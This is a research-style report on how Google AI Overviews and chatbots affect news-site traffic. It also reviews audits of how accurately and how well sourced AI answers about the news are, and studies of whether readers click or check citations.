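Suppose a site would get 30% of its visits from search without overviews. If overviews appear on 41% of searches and remove 40% of the clicks from those searches, the site loses 0.30 × 0.41 × 0.40, or about 5% of all its visits. At the 13.7% trigger rate for trending queries, it loses 1.6%.

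The 30% is only a round number. Search supplied 36.5% of the *New York Times*'s web traffic in April 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and Dreyfus estimates that it supplies about half for major news sites. Chartbeat's figure for North America is much lower, at 12%, but it is a share of page views rather than visits, and AI overviews may already have reduced it.

| Visits from search without overviews | Total loss at a 13.7% trigger rate | Total loss at a 41% trigger rate |
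|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The formula assumes that searches with an overview would otherwise have produced as many clicks as searches without one. This was roughly true in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but it may not be true of news. People who search for a newspaper by name nearly always want to visit it, and they hardly ever see an overview. Those searches produce many clicks that overviews don't reduce, so the actual loss could be smaller than the estimate in the table.

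Other assumptions could make the estimates too low. The formula leaves out AI Mode and chatbots, and it assumes that people who stop at a summary today are just as likely to search for news tomorrow. It also counts each click lost to a summary as one lost visit, although a reader who arrives from search may come back later without searching.

The estimates fit what publishers have seen in their total traffic. Chartbeat found that average weekly page views across its publishers fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, and told them this was within the normal range, according to mind Media. A loss of 2% or even 5% would be hard to distinguish from changes of that size, so *Le Monde* and *Le Temps* could both be losing visits to overviews while their total audience looks stable.

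The estimates fit the falls in search traffic much less well. They imply a loss of 5.5% of search visits at the lower trigger rate and 16.4% at the higher one, well short of Chartbeat's 33% and 40%. Overviews would have to go from appearing on no searches to appearing on every search to cause a 40% fall by themselves.

Even 16.4% is too high for a year-on-year comparison, because Google was already showing overviews at the start. If the share of searches that trigger an overview rose from Pew's 18% to 41%, search visits would fall by about 10%. Overviews could therefore explain perhaps a quarter or a third of the yearly falls. AI as a whole may explain more, but a publisher's traffic chart doesn't show how much.

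Casual readers are more exposed than the average visitor. The 30% in the example is an average over everyone who visits the site, including people who open it every morning. Someone who reaches news sites only through search would lose 5.5% or 16.4% of their visits, compared with the average of 1.6% or 4.9%, while someone who finds all their news on Instagram would lose none.

These losses would grow if Google showed overviews on more news searches, as it might if they became more accurate. If overviews appeared on 64.7% of news searches, the rate Xu and colleagues found for questions, a reader who relies on search would make 26% fewer visits.

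## How accurate and well sourced AI answers about news are

Since early 2025, auditors have published error rates for AI answers about the news that range from under 5% to more than 50%. The rates vary largely because the auditors count different things as errors.

### What journalists found in 2025

In February 2025 the BBC published an audit of the AI assistants ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Perplexity. It found significant problems in 51% of the 362 answers to news questions it had collected in December 2024. Around the same time, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

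The BBC then repeated its audit on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers, including some to questions that individual broadcasters had added. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions:

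| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% |
| Sourcing, such as a link that doesn't support the claim | 31% |
| Accuracy, including altered quotations | 20% |
| Too little context for a non-expert | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |

Only 20% of the answers had a significant accuracy problem, so more than half of the 45% that were faulty must have failed for other reasons, mostly poor sourcing.

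Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. Its sourcing was seriously wrong in 72% of answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two assistants. It often credited a broadcaster with a claim but linked to another site or to nothing. The EBU began every question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and suspects that this contributed to the problem. Casual readers don't usually type that, so they may see fewer such errors. The four assistants were about equally accurate, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

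Many of the inaccurate answers were out of date. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The assistants did much worse on some subjects than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of questions could therefore have produced a very different average.

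The share of answers that journalists judged to have significant accuracy problems ranged from 8% at one broadcaster to 40% at another. The assistants may be worse in some languages, but the EBU accepts that some journalists were probably stricter than others.

The EBU compared the BBC's own results from the two rounds to see whether the assistants had improved. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to put down to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but that difference could easily be chance, because the second round had only 237 BBC answers. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't become more accurate. The comparison may understate the improvement, because the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second.

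There seems to have been no third round. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page about the study by the German broadcaster DW, says that EBU members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

### Questions about the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on stories only hours old. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles for the day into 25 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, about specific details such as a figure or a place. Six models then answered all 2,100 questions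 with web search switched on.

The researchers also altered some of the English questions so that they contained a mistake. The last column gives the results for those.

| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Questions containing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
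| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested |

The six models' scores on ordinary questions are a large improvement over earlier systems. In a similar test based on English-language news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

However, people who ask a search engine about the news don't supply five possible answers. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions both with and without the options. The models got 86.9% right with the options and about 71% without them. Blind guessing explains only about 3 percentage points of this gap, since a model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 87%. The options probably also show a model which detail the question is about. The better models lost less. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 11 percentage points and Grok 4's by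 13.

Some answers marked wrong in this test were reasonable. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping sources put the figure at 10% to 12%. A model that relied on the English sources was marked wrong. The researchers call answers like this "smart wrong".

Of the 1,497 errors, 39% occurred because the model found nothing useful, and another 33% because it found a page on the right subject but with different details. Only 3% occurred because it misread the right page. Better writing and reasoning would therefore fix few of these errors unless search also improved.

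Missing a story is a particular concern for local news, because the facts in BBC stories are unusually easy to find elsewhere. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet hardly ever cited the BBC, yet they answered 85% and 90% of the questions correctly, so they must have found most of the facts on other sites. But the Eastmere council's vote on the swimming pool might appear in only one local paper. If the search missed that story, it could not find the new closing date on any other page.

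The models also did worse in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. When they answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because the researchers searched from servers in the United States and BBC Hindi carries more local stories.

### When the question contains a mistake

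Casual readers often remember a story only roughly, so they may search for something that didn't quite happen. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about North American news and added "insufficient information" as a sixth answer option. For example, one article reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation.

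A model that answered "53%" lost the point because it had accepted the false attribution. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of the altered questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 20%. This test is harsh, since a reader who learns the right percentage but credits the wrong organisation has still learned something true. Wrong answers to other altered questions could mislead people more seriously. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, and a model could mistakenly answer with the article's description of the nine people who had died.

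Chatbots handled false claims much better in a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The two organisations wrote 30 questions based on propaganda from Russia, China and Iran, including why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot spotted that falsehood. Well-known propaganda is probably easier to recognise than a small factual slip, because journalists and fact-checkers have often already written about it.

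In the same test, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). This is a reason not to apply results for chatbots to AI Overviews, since casual readers are most likely to see the summaries.

### How accuracy rose while grounding fell

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, whose report appears in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

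Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the correct answers. In October they failed to do so for 37% of them, and in February for 56%. Combining the two measures gives the result for every 100 searches:

| Result per 100 searches | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

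Readers were therefore more likely to get a correct answer in February, but less likely to get one they could confirm by following the links. Oumi's results don't show why. The newer model may have learned more of the answers in training and relied less on the pages it retrieved. It may also have written longer answers, with more details that the linked pages might not support.

One wrong overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum, when the correct year was 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, a Facebook post didn't mention the opening, a travel blog was vague about the date, and Wikipedia gave both years. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in a hall of fame, even though it linked to the right page, which listed him as a member.

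Google told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA, which OpenAI created, contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in SimpleQA don't explain the improvement, because Oumi used the same questions both times. Mistakes in the answer key would usually make Google's answers look worse than they were.

Google's second objection is stronger, especially for news. SimpleQA tests settled facts, such as the year a museum opened, so the 91% is weak evidence of how accurately AI Overviews answer questions about current events, where a fact may have changed the day before.

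Oumi's results call for further caution because Oumi used AI to check the answers, and that AI can make mistakes too. Google may also give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search a few seconds apart, so running each question once gives only a rough idea of what different people would see.

The *Times* also reported an estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about 570 million searches an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers. But many searches have no overview, and many questions are easier than SimpleQA's, so the true number could be far lower.

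The report opens with a case closer to news. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a headline about the widow of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." A *Daily Mail* article about his death appeared just below it.

### Whether the links support the claims

Xu and colleagues measured how well cited pages supported the claims in a larger and more typical set of AI Overviews. They used a language model to split 7,491 overviews from their sample of trending searches into 98,020 separate claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

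| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the 11% of claims that the researchers call unsupported. Their 4.1% figure for contradicted claims includes claims on which the cited pages disagreed.

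The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The researchers didn't collect text from Facebook, YouTube and other social media, so a claim that came from a video would look unsupported. If social media supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the 11% figure, because the temperatures on the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers read them.

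Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. The cited pages supported about 94% of the claims in overviews about politics, which was better than average.

The 11% is a share of claims, while Oumi's 56% is a share of answers, so the two can't be compared directly. The average overview makes about 13 claims, so even a small share of unsupported claims can affect many overviews. If they were spread at random, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one. The actual figure was 58%, because unsupported claims tended to occur together. That is close to Oumi's result, so the two studies don't contradict each other, although the match may be partly a coincidence, since Oumi asked different questions and considered only correct answers.

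A claim can be supported by its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post ranking himself as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google repeated the ranking. The answer matched its source, so a check like the one Xu and colleagues ran would have counted it as supported. Google told the *Times* that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make.

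The quality of the sources therefore matters too. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary links on the first page. But the top three ordinary links scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. People click most on the links near the top, so overviews may not draw on better sources than readers would have chosen. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they backed up the claims.

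Counting an AI's citations doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or well supported. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth out of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and ranked third. In the EBU study, the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched without supporting it.

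### What a fact check misses

Every detail in a summary can be right and the reader can still come away with the wrong idea. The journalists in the EBU study looked for this kind of failure, and their examples show why it's hard to catch by checking facts one at a time:

- ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Scientists had recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer implied 11% when the real result was 86%.
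- Copilot gave the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as if it were a fact, although several economists had rejected it.
- Copilot described the effort to raise the sunken yacht *Bayesian* but left out the death of a diver, which had caused a long delay.
- Several assistants mentioned an early estimate that the Myanmar earthquake might have killed between 10,000 and 100,000 people. They did not explain that a forecasting model had given this range a probability of only 35%.

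Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, and the other three assistants in roughly 10%. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. If so, it will be hard to make summaries complete without making them longer and somewhat less convenient.

Assistants also rarely admit that nobody knows the answer yet. They refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the EBU study, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when a good reporter would have told readers what was still unknown. A summary written an hour after an earthquake could give the latest death toll correctly and still mislead people if it didn't say the number was likely to rise.

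The share of answers with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13% between the BBC's two rounds. More recent audits suggest that problems with context remain. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but gave conspiracy theories a degree of legitimacy, particularly when users led them there gradually. A casual reader who asks one question is less exposed to this than someone in a long conversation.

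### Tests from the autumn of 2026

The most recent large test concerned the American midterm elections in November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) is based on 151,872 answers to common voter questions in 63 closely fought races. The answers came from seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Accuracy varied a good deal between systems, with significant gaps between English and Spanish as well.

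NPR reported the results for practical questions, such as how and when to vote. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, gives these figures for October:

- 13.9% of the answers were inaccurate or out of date.
- 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline.
- Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer out of three, Copilot in one out of four and ChatGPT in one out of ten.

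If each system answered about the same number of questions, the other four, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, must have averaged about 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings.

Newer systems can evidently still get important facts wrong, even when the correct answer is on an official website. But voting rules are not typical of news. They vary by place, and old versions stay online for years, so a system can easily retrieve the wrong page. They also change more slowly than a breaking story.

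*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or out of date. An incomplete answer may contain no inaccuracies, so this figure can't be compared with the 13.9% to show improvement.

The voting and propaganda tests cover AI services from the second half of 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated a broad audit of AI answers about everyday news, like the EBU's, with models released since mid-2026.

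### Why the figures don't form a trend

Someone who put the main results in order of date might conclude that errors halved between 2025 and early 2026 and then rose again:

| Audit | Answers collected | Questions | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May and June 2025 | News questions from audiences | A significant accuracy problem | 20% of answers |
| Suzgun and colleagues, with options | February 2026 | Details of the day's BBC stories | A different answer from the article's | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
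| The Star (Oumi's test) | February 2026 | General knowledge | A wrong answer | 9% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | Trending searches | A claim the cited pages don't support | 11% of claims |
| Suzgun and colleagues, without options | April 2026 | Details of the day's BBC stories | A different answer from the article's | About 29% of answers |
| Bot Mutiny (NPR's figures) | October 2026 | How and when to vote | An inaccurate or outdated answer | 13.9% of answers |

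That conclusion would be wrong because the rows measure different things. Oumi checked whether an answer was true, Xu and colleagues checked whether it matched its links, and Suzgun and colleagues checked whether it matched one particular article. If a summary gave the new closing date for the Eastmere pool but linked to Monday's story, which gave the old date, Oumi would count the answer as correct, and Xu and colleagues would count the date as contradicted. If the summary gave the old date with the same link, Oumi would count the answer as wrong, and Xu and colleagues would count the date as supported.

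The studies also differed in who judged the answers. In the EBU study, journalists decided for themselves whether a problem was "significant", while AI models did most of the marking in the others. A journalist may notice a missing fact that an AI checker with a list of claims would not look for. A tired or strict journalist may also mark down an answer that most readers would find adequate.

Comparisons over time are more reliable when the same auditors repeat the same test. The BBC found fewer problems in its second round than in its first, and Oumi found fewer wrong answers in its second run. Both results are consistent with the long rise in scores on news quizzes. AI answers have therefore almost certainly become more accurate, but it is much less certain that their sourcing has improved. Sourcing got better between the BBC's two rounds for every assistant except Gemini, but Oumi later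 found that Google's links had got worse.

### What "accurate enough for news" would have to mean

A single pass mark wouldn't suit every reader. In the model of the click, the parent who is about to pay for swimming lessons can rely on a summary once its accuracy reaches 0.89, and the curious neighbour once it reaches 0.57. If the pool question is like Oumi's questions, 91% is enough for both of them. If it is more like an open question about the day's news, for which the six models averaged about 71%, it is enough only for the neighbour. (The model uses the accuracy that readers perceive, so this assumes that they judge the summaries correctly.)

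Suzgun and colleagues also did not compare the accuracy of AI answers with that of news sites. They treated the BBC's articles as the correct answers, so the BBC would have scored 100% whatever mistakes it had made. They also had no time to test human readers on the same questions. Someone who skims an article on a phone may remember the wrong figure, so a summary that is right nine times out of ten could leave that person no worse informed than the article would.

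A fair test would ask questions exactly as casual readers type them, mistakes included, on the service those readers use. It would include stories that only a small local paper had covered, and it would repeat each question as the story developed. Journalists would judge each answer by what was known when it was given. If the facts were still unsettled, an answer that said so would pass, and a confident guess would fail even if it later proved right.

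The most useful measure would be the share of answers that leave a reader with an important false belief. The election researchers came close by reporting that 13.9% of answers contained an inaccuracy and 5.9% could mislead a voter. For news, this measure would exclude a death toll rounded to the nearest hundred but include an accurate report of an arrest that omitted the suspect's release.

Grounding, meaning how well the linked sources support an answer, needs its own standard because its purpose is to let readers check the answer. It doesn't directly help readers who never open the links, but anyone who doubts the answer needs a source that shows whether it is right. In Oumi's second test, only 40 out of 100 answers about facts that don't change were both correct and fully supported.

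AI answers seem accurate enough for many low-stakes questions about settled facts, including facts that were once news. No audit has yet found that they are accurate enough when people ask about developing stories in their own words.

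## Whether accuracy and source links change what readers do

AI answers have become more accurate. If readers check news sites because they worry about errors, they should notice the improvement and check less. But if readers use AI summaries mainly for convenience, few casual readers were checking to begin with.

### Who clicks through from a chatbot

The Digital News Report 2026 asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to news sources. About 4% said they always or often click through from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media, Amy Ross Arguedas told the Reuters Institute's podcast.

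These are shares of everyone in the survey, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. Among people who do, the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The two figures are consistent because about 100 out of 1,000 people use a chatbot for news in a given week, and 42% of those 100 is about 4% of the 1,000.

Comparing a share of chatbot users with a share of everyone can be misleading. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) sets the 4%, which is a share of everyone, beside the 44% of chatbot users who trust news from chatbots, and concludes that almost nobody clicks through. But among chatbot users, about as many say they click often as say they trust the answers. The 4% also can't show that chatbot users click less than search engine users, because far more people use search engines.

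According to The Decoder, 18% of people who call themselves news lovers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of casual consumers. If chatbot users in both groups click source links equally often, which the published figures don't establish, only about 3% of casual consumers regularly go from a chatbot to a news source.

### How many clicks depend on doubt

Chatbot users who click through most often say they want more detail (51%), while 44% say they want to verify facts and 43% to check the source. People who arrive from search engines or social media are less likely to give the last two reasons.

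If people click partly to check the answers, they should click less as they trust the answers more. The survey sets only loose limits on how much less, because people could give several reasons for clicking. At most 87% of those who click named either kind of checking (44% plus 43%, if nobody named both), and they could also have other reasons to click. So if nobody needed to check any more, anywhere from none to 87% of those who click would stop.

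The maximum falls to 49% if everyone who wants more detail would click for that reason alone. But some people may need both reasons. In the model of the click, suppose a reader values the detail at 3 and checking the summary at another 3, while the effort of visiting the site is 5. The reader clicks because the total value, 6, exceeds the effort. Once the reader fully trusts the summary, the visit is worth only 3, so the reader doesn't click, despite still wanting the detail.

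### What people say and what they do

Ross Arguedas warned that people may forget how often they click, or exaggerate because clicking sounds like the right thing to do. Other surveys have the same problem. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that makes public service advertisements. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes.

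For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people in March 2024 to put ten questions each to a website that returned answers from ChatGPT. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one or five. Those who saw citations checked them for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Some of these checks may not have involved opening the page, because people could see its address by resting the mouse on the citation.

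This experiment suggests that people who say they check may be telling the truth. About 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least once, though those who checked did so for an average of only 2.3 answers out of ten.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave people more reason to check. They had 12 students use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students still seldom clicked on the references, and their satisfaction remained high even with chatbots whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few to support precise estimates, but their behaviour fits the pattern in the larger studies:

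| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | People who say they check AI output at least sometimes | 75% |
| GIJN | Chatbot users who say they always or often click through to news sources | 42% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click at least one media link in an answer | 26% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on references in ChatGPT, the highest rate of the nine chatbots | About 12% |
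| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations that people checked | 9.8% |
| Pew's browsing study | Visits to pages with a summary in which people clicked a source it cited | 1% |

The 26% comes from Ipsos's survey for the Association of Online Publishers. The share was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. People expected to click most in AI Mode, but participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment clicked less there than on Google's usual page. Reeves also reports that an AI Overview made people 18% less likely to click through to a source, while the experiment found a 40% drop in clicks. A publishers' group has an interest in showing that AI does harm, so its bias doesn't explain why the 18% figure is lower. People may overestimate how often they would click once they have an answer.

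Checking doesn't always lead to a news site, either. About a quarter of the people who answered Kelley and colleagues on this point said they compared AI output with other sources. Some relied on their own knowledge, some asked another AI tool, and others searched Google, where they might see a second AI summary. Someone who doubts what ChatGPT says about the Eastmere pool could find the same date in an AI Overview and feel reassured without visiting the local paper's site.

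### Whether readers notice errors

Readers seem to notice some errors without becoming more sceptical of the system that made them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants dealt with an assistant that made true claims and others with one that made false claims. In two of the experiments, some participants received no feedback on whether the claims were true, and false claims persuaded them less often than true ones did. But in the final round, those whose assistant had been wrong trusted it just as much as those whose assistant had been right.

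The researchers had expected people who noticed falsehoods to trust the assistant less. They suggest that people may need someone else to confirm their suspicions before they trust it less, and point out that such confirmation is rare outside an experiment.

News readers get such feedback on only some facts. A person who goes to the Eastmere pool and finds it closed learns that the summary was wrong. Someone who reads an inflated death toll from a distant earthquake may never find out. Heavy news readers have a better chance, because they may see the correct number in another story. If casual readers get less feedback, their trust should respond more slowly when summaries improve or get worse. None of these experiments tested this difference.

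Without feedback, people have to judge by how an answer looks. About 11% of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question said they checked results that seemed suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. The researchers warn that this approach fails when errors are hard to spot, and that people may become less or more inclined to check as mistakes get rarer or subtler. Tone is no better guide. According to CJR, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found that AI systems can sound certain when they are wrong and hesitant when they are right.

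*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants did not notice an AI summary on the results page. The researchers suggest that its label was too small, or that people who knew little about AI took it for ordinary search results.

### Trusting answers that contain mistakes

People can trust a tool they know makes mistakes, but the error argument depends on trust being a belief about accuracy. Kelley and colleagues found that people who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes and 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with people who weren't familiar with it.

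Usefulness was much more closely associated with trust. People who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of trusting it, compared with those who thought it wasn't useful. This fits the convenience argument, because people who say they trust AI may partly mean that it does what they need. But the survey asked about generative AI in general, including tools for writing and making images, and people might use a stricter standard for news.

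Americans' attitudes to search summaries are similarly mixed. In August 2025, 53% of those who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025). Another 46% had little or no trust in them. One in five found them very or extremely useful, and about half found them somewhat useful.

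Six months later, 60% of American adults said they read the summaries, including 72% of those under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). Even if every adult had seen a summary and everyone with some trust in the summaries read them, that would account for only 53% of adults. Unless trust rose between the two surveys, some people must read summaries they don't much trust.

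Interviews help explain why. People in Hagar's study accepted imperfect answers because they were convenient. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, separately interviewed 53 people. CJR reports that they liked getting information focused on exactly what they wanted to know. They also saw chatbots as supplements to reporting rather than substitutes for it, which suggests that convenience hadn't made news sites unnecessary to them.

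Voitl and Roth (2026), in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, add that habitual users in the CNTI study kept trusting chatbots despite factual errors and outdated answers. Many interviewees worried about political bias in traditional news but considered chatbots neutral. Voitl and Roth are critics of AI summaries and describe the study only briefly.

Even if their account is right, people who lost their trust in chatbots would probably have stopped using them, so they wouldn't be among the habitual users. The same problem affects the Digital News Report's finding that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may increase trust in them, but people who already trust them are also more likely to use them.

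### Citations as a reason not to click

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Some people saw answers with citations picked at random from other participants' questions. They trusted those answers less than answers with relevant citations, but more than answers with none.

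Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent the American population. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, immigration and inflation, and the researchers varied the presentation. Adding links made people trust an answer more, and invalid or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones did.

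Readers may have found the random citations in the smaller experiment easier to spot because an address about an unrelated subject looks wrong straight away, while a broken link to a plausible page looks fine until someone clicks on it. Both experiments suggest that weaker support from sources may do little to reduce readers' trust. Oumi found that more of Google's correct answers lacked full support from their links, a change few readers would have noticed.

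Readers' trust in an AI answer also depends on how much they trust the source it cites. In the Ipsos survey of 1,000 British people, reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), more than 90% trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the cited source. The figure was about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

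The publishers who paid for this survey want AI companies to recognise the value of their names, so they had an interest in the result. People who have just rated a newspaper may also try to give a consistent rating to an answer that cites it. In everyday use, readers might not notice the newspaper's name. But the result agrees with Hagar's interviews and suggests that a good reputation can reduce visits to a newspaper's website.

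The way a page displays its sources also affects what people do with them. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a controversial subject with a chatbot and write a short essay about it. One group saw no sources, and the other four saw them in different layouts:

| Layout | Times the mouse rested on a source, per person | Clicks on sources, per person |
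|---|---|---|
| List that people had to open | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Preview when the mouse rested on a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Full list below the answer | 26.7 | Below 0.85 |
| Sidebar next to the answer | 24.0 | Below 0.85 |

People who saw the full details of each source moved the mouse over them more often but did not click more. People clicked least when they could see a preview. Each person asked the chatbot nearly five questions on average, so people with the preview clicked about once for every 15 answers, compared with about once for every five or six among people with the list they had to open. The preview may have told people enough about a source to satisfy them. These numbers are small, so chance could explain some of the difference.

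Better citations could therefore help readers judge an answer without bringing publishers many more visits. The layouts also made little difference to how credible or satisfying people found the answers.

### Doubt doesn't always lead to a visit

If people click because they doubt an answer, a warning that it may be wrong should make them click more, but Li and Aral found that something close to such a warning made them click less. They highlighted parts of an answer to show how confident the AI was in them. Some people saw only low-confidence passages highlighted, in orange, while others also saw high-confidence passages in green. Both versions reduced people's trust, and highlighting also made them spend less time on the answer.

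Some people may have given up on the question when they saw that the answer was unreliable, like those in Reeves's survey who feel no need to click when they distrust the source. The model of the click doesn't cover this case because it applies only to readers who still want the right answer, and a casual reader with little interest in the subject may not want it.

The two large experiments on citations also found conflicting relationships between trust and clicking. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI answers clicked more but spent less time on the answers. Ding and colleagues found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked.

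One reason may be that the experiments counted different actions. In Li and Aral's experiment, people clicked on the basic AI answer even though it had no reference links, so some of those clicks can't have been visits to sources. People who trust an answer might also click because it makes them want to read more, while people who distrust it click to check it.

Neither experiment shows that trust changed how often people clicked. In one, someone interested in gun control might both trust the answer and want to explore it. In the other, people may have checked an answer because they distrusted it, or come to distrust it because of what they found. Adding links to an answer increased clicking in Li and Aral's experiment, as expected, because the links gave people something to click on.

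The best evidence for the error argument comes from respondents who told Kelley and colleagues that they used to check AI results but came to trust them and now felt less need to. Others gave reasons for not checking that better accuracy wouldn't change, such as using AI only for unimportant things, wanting to save time or, in one case, laziness. The researchers did not count how many people gave each reason, so we can't tell from the survey which argument applies to more people.

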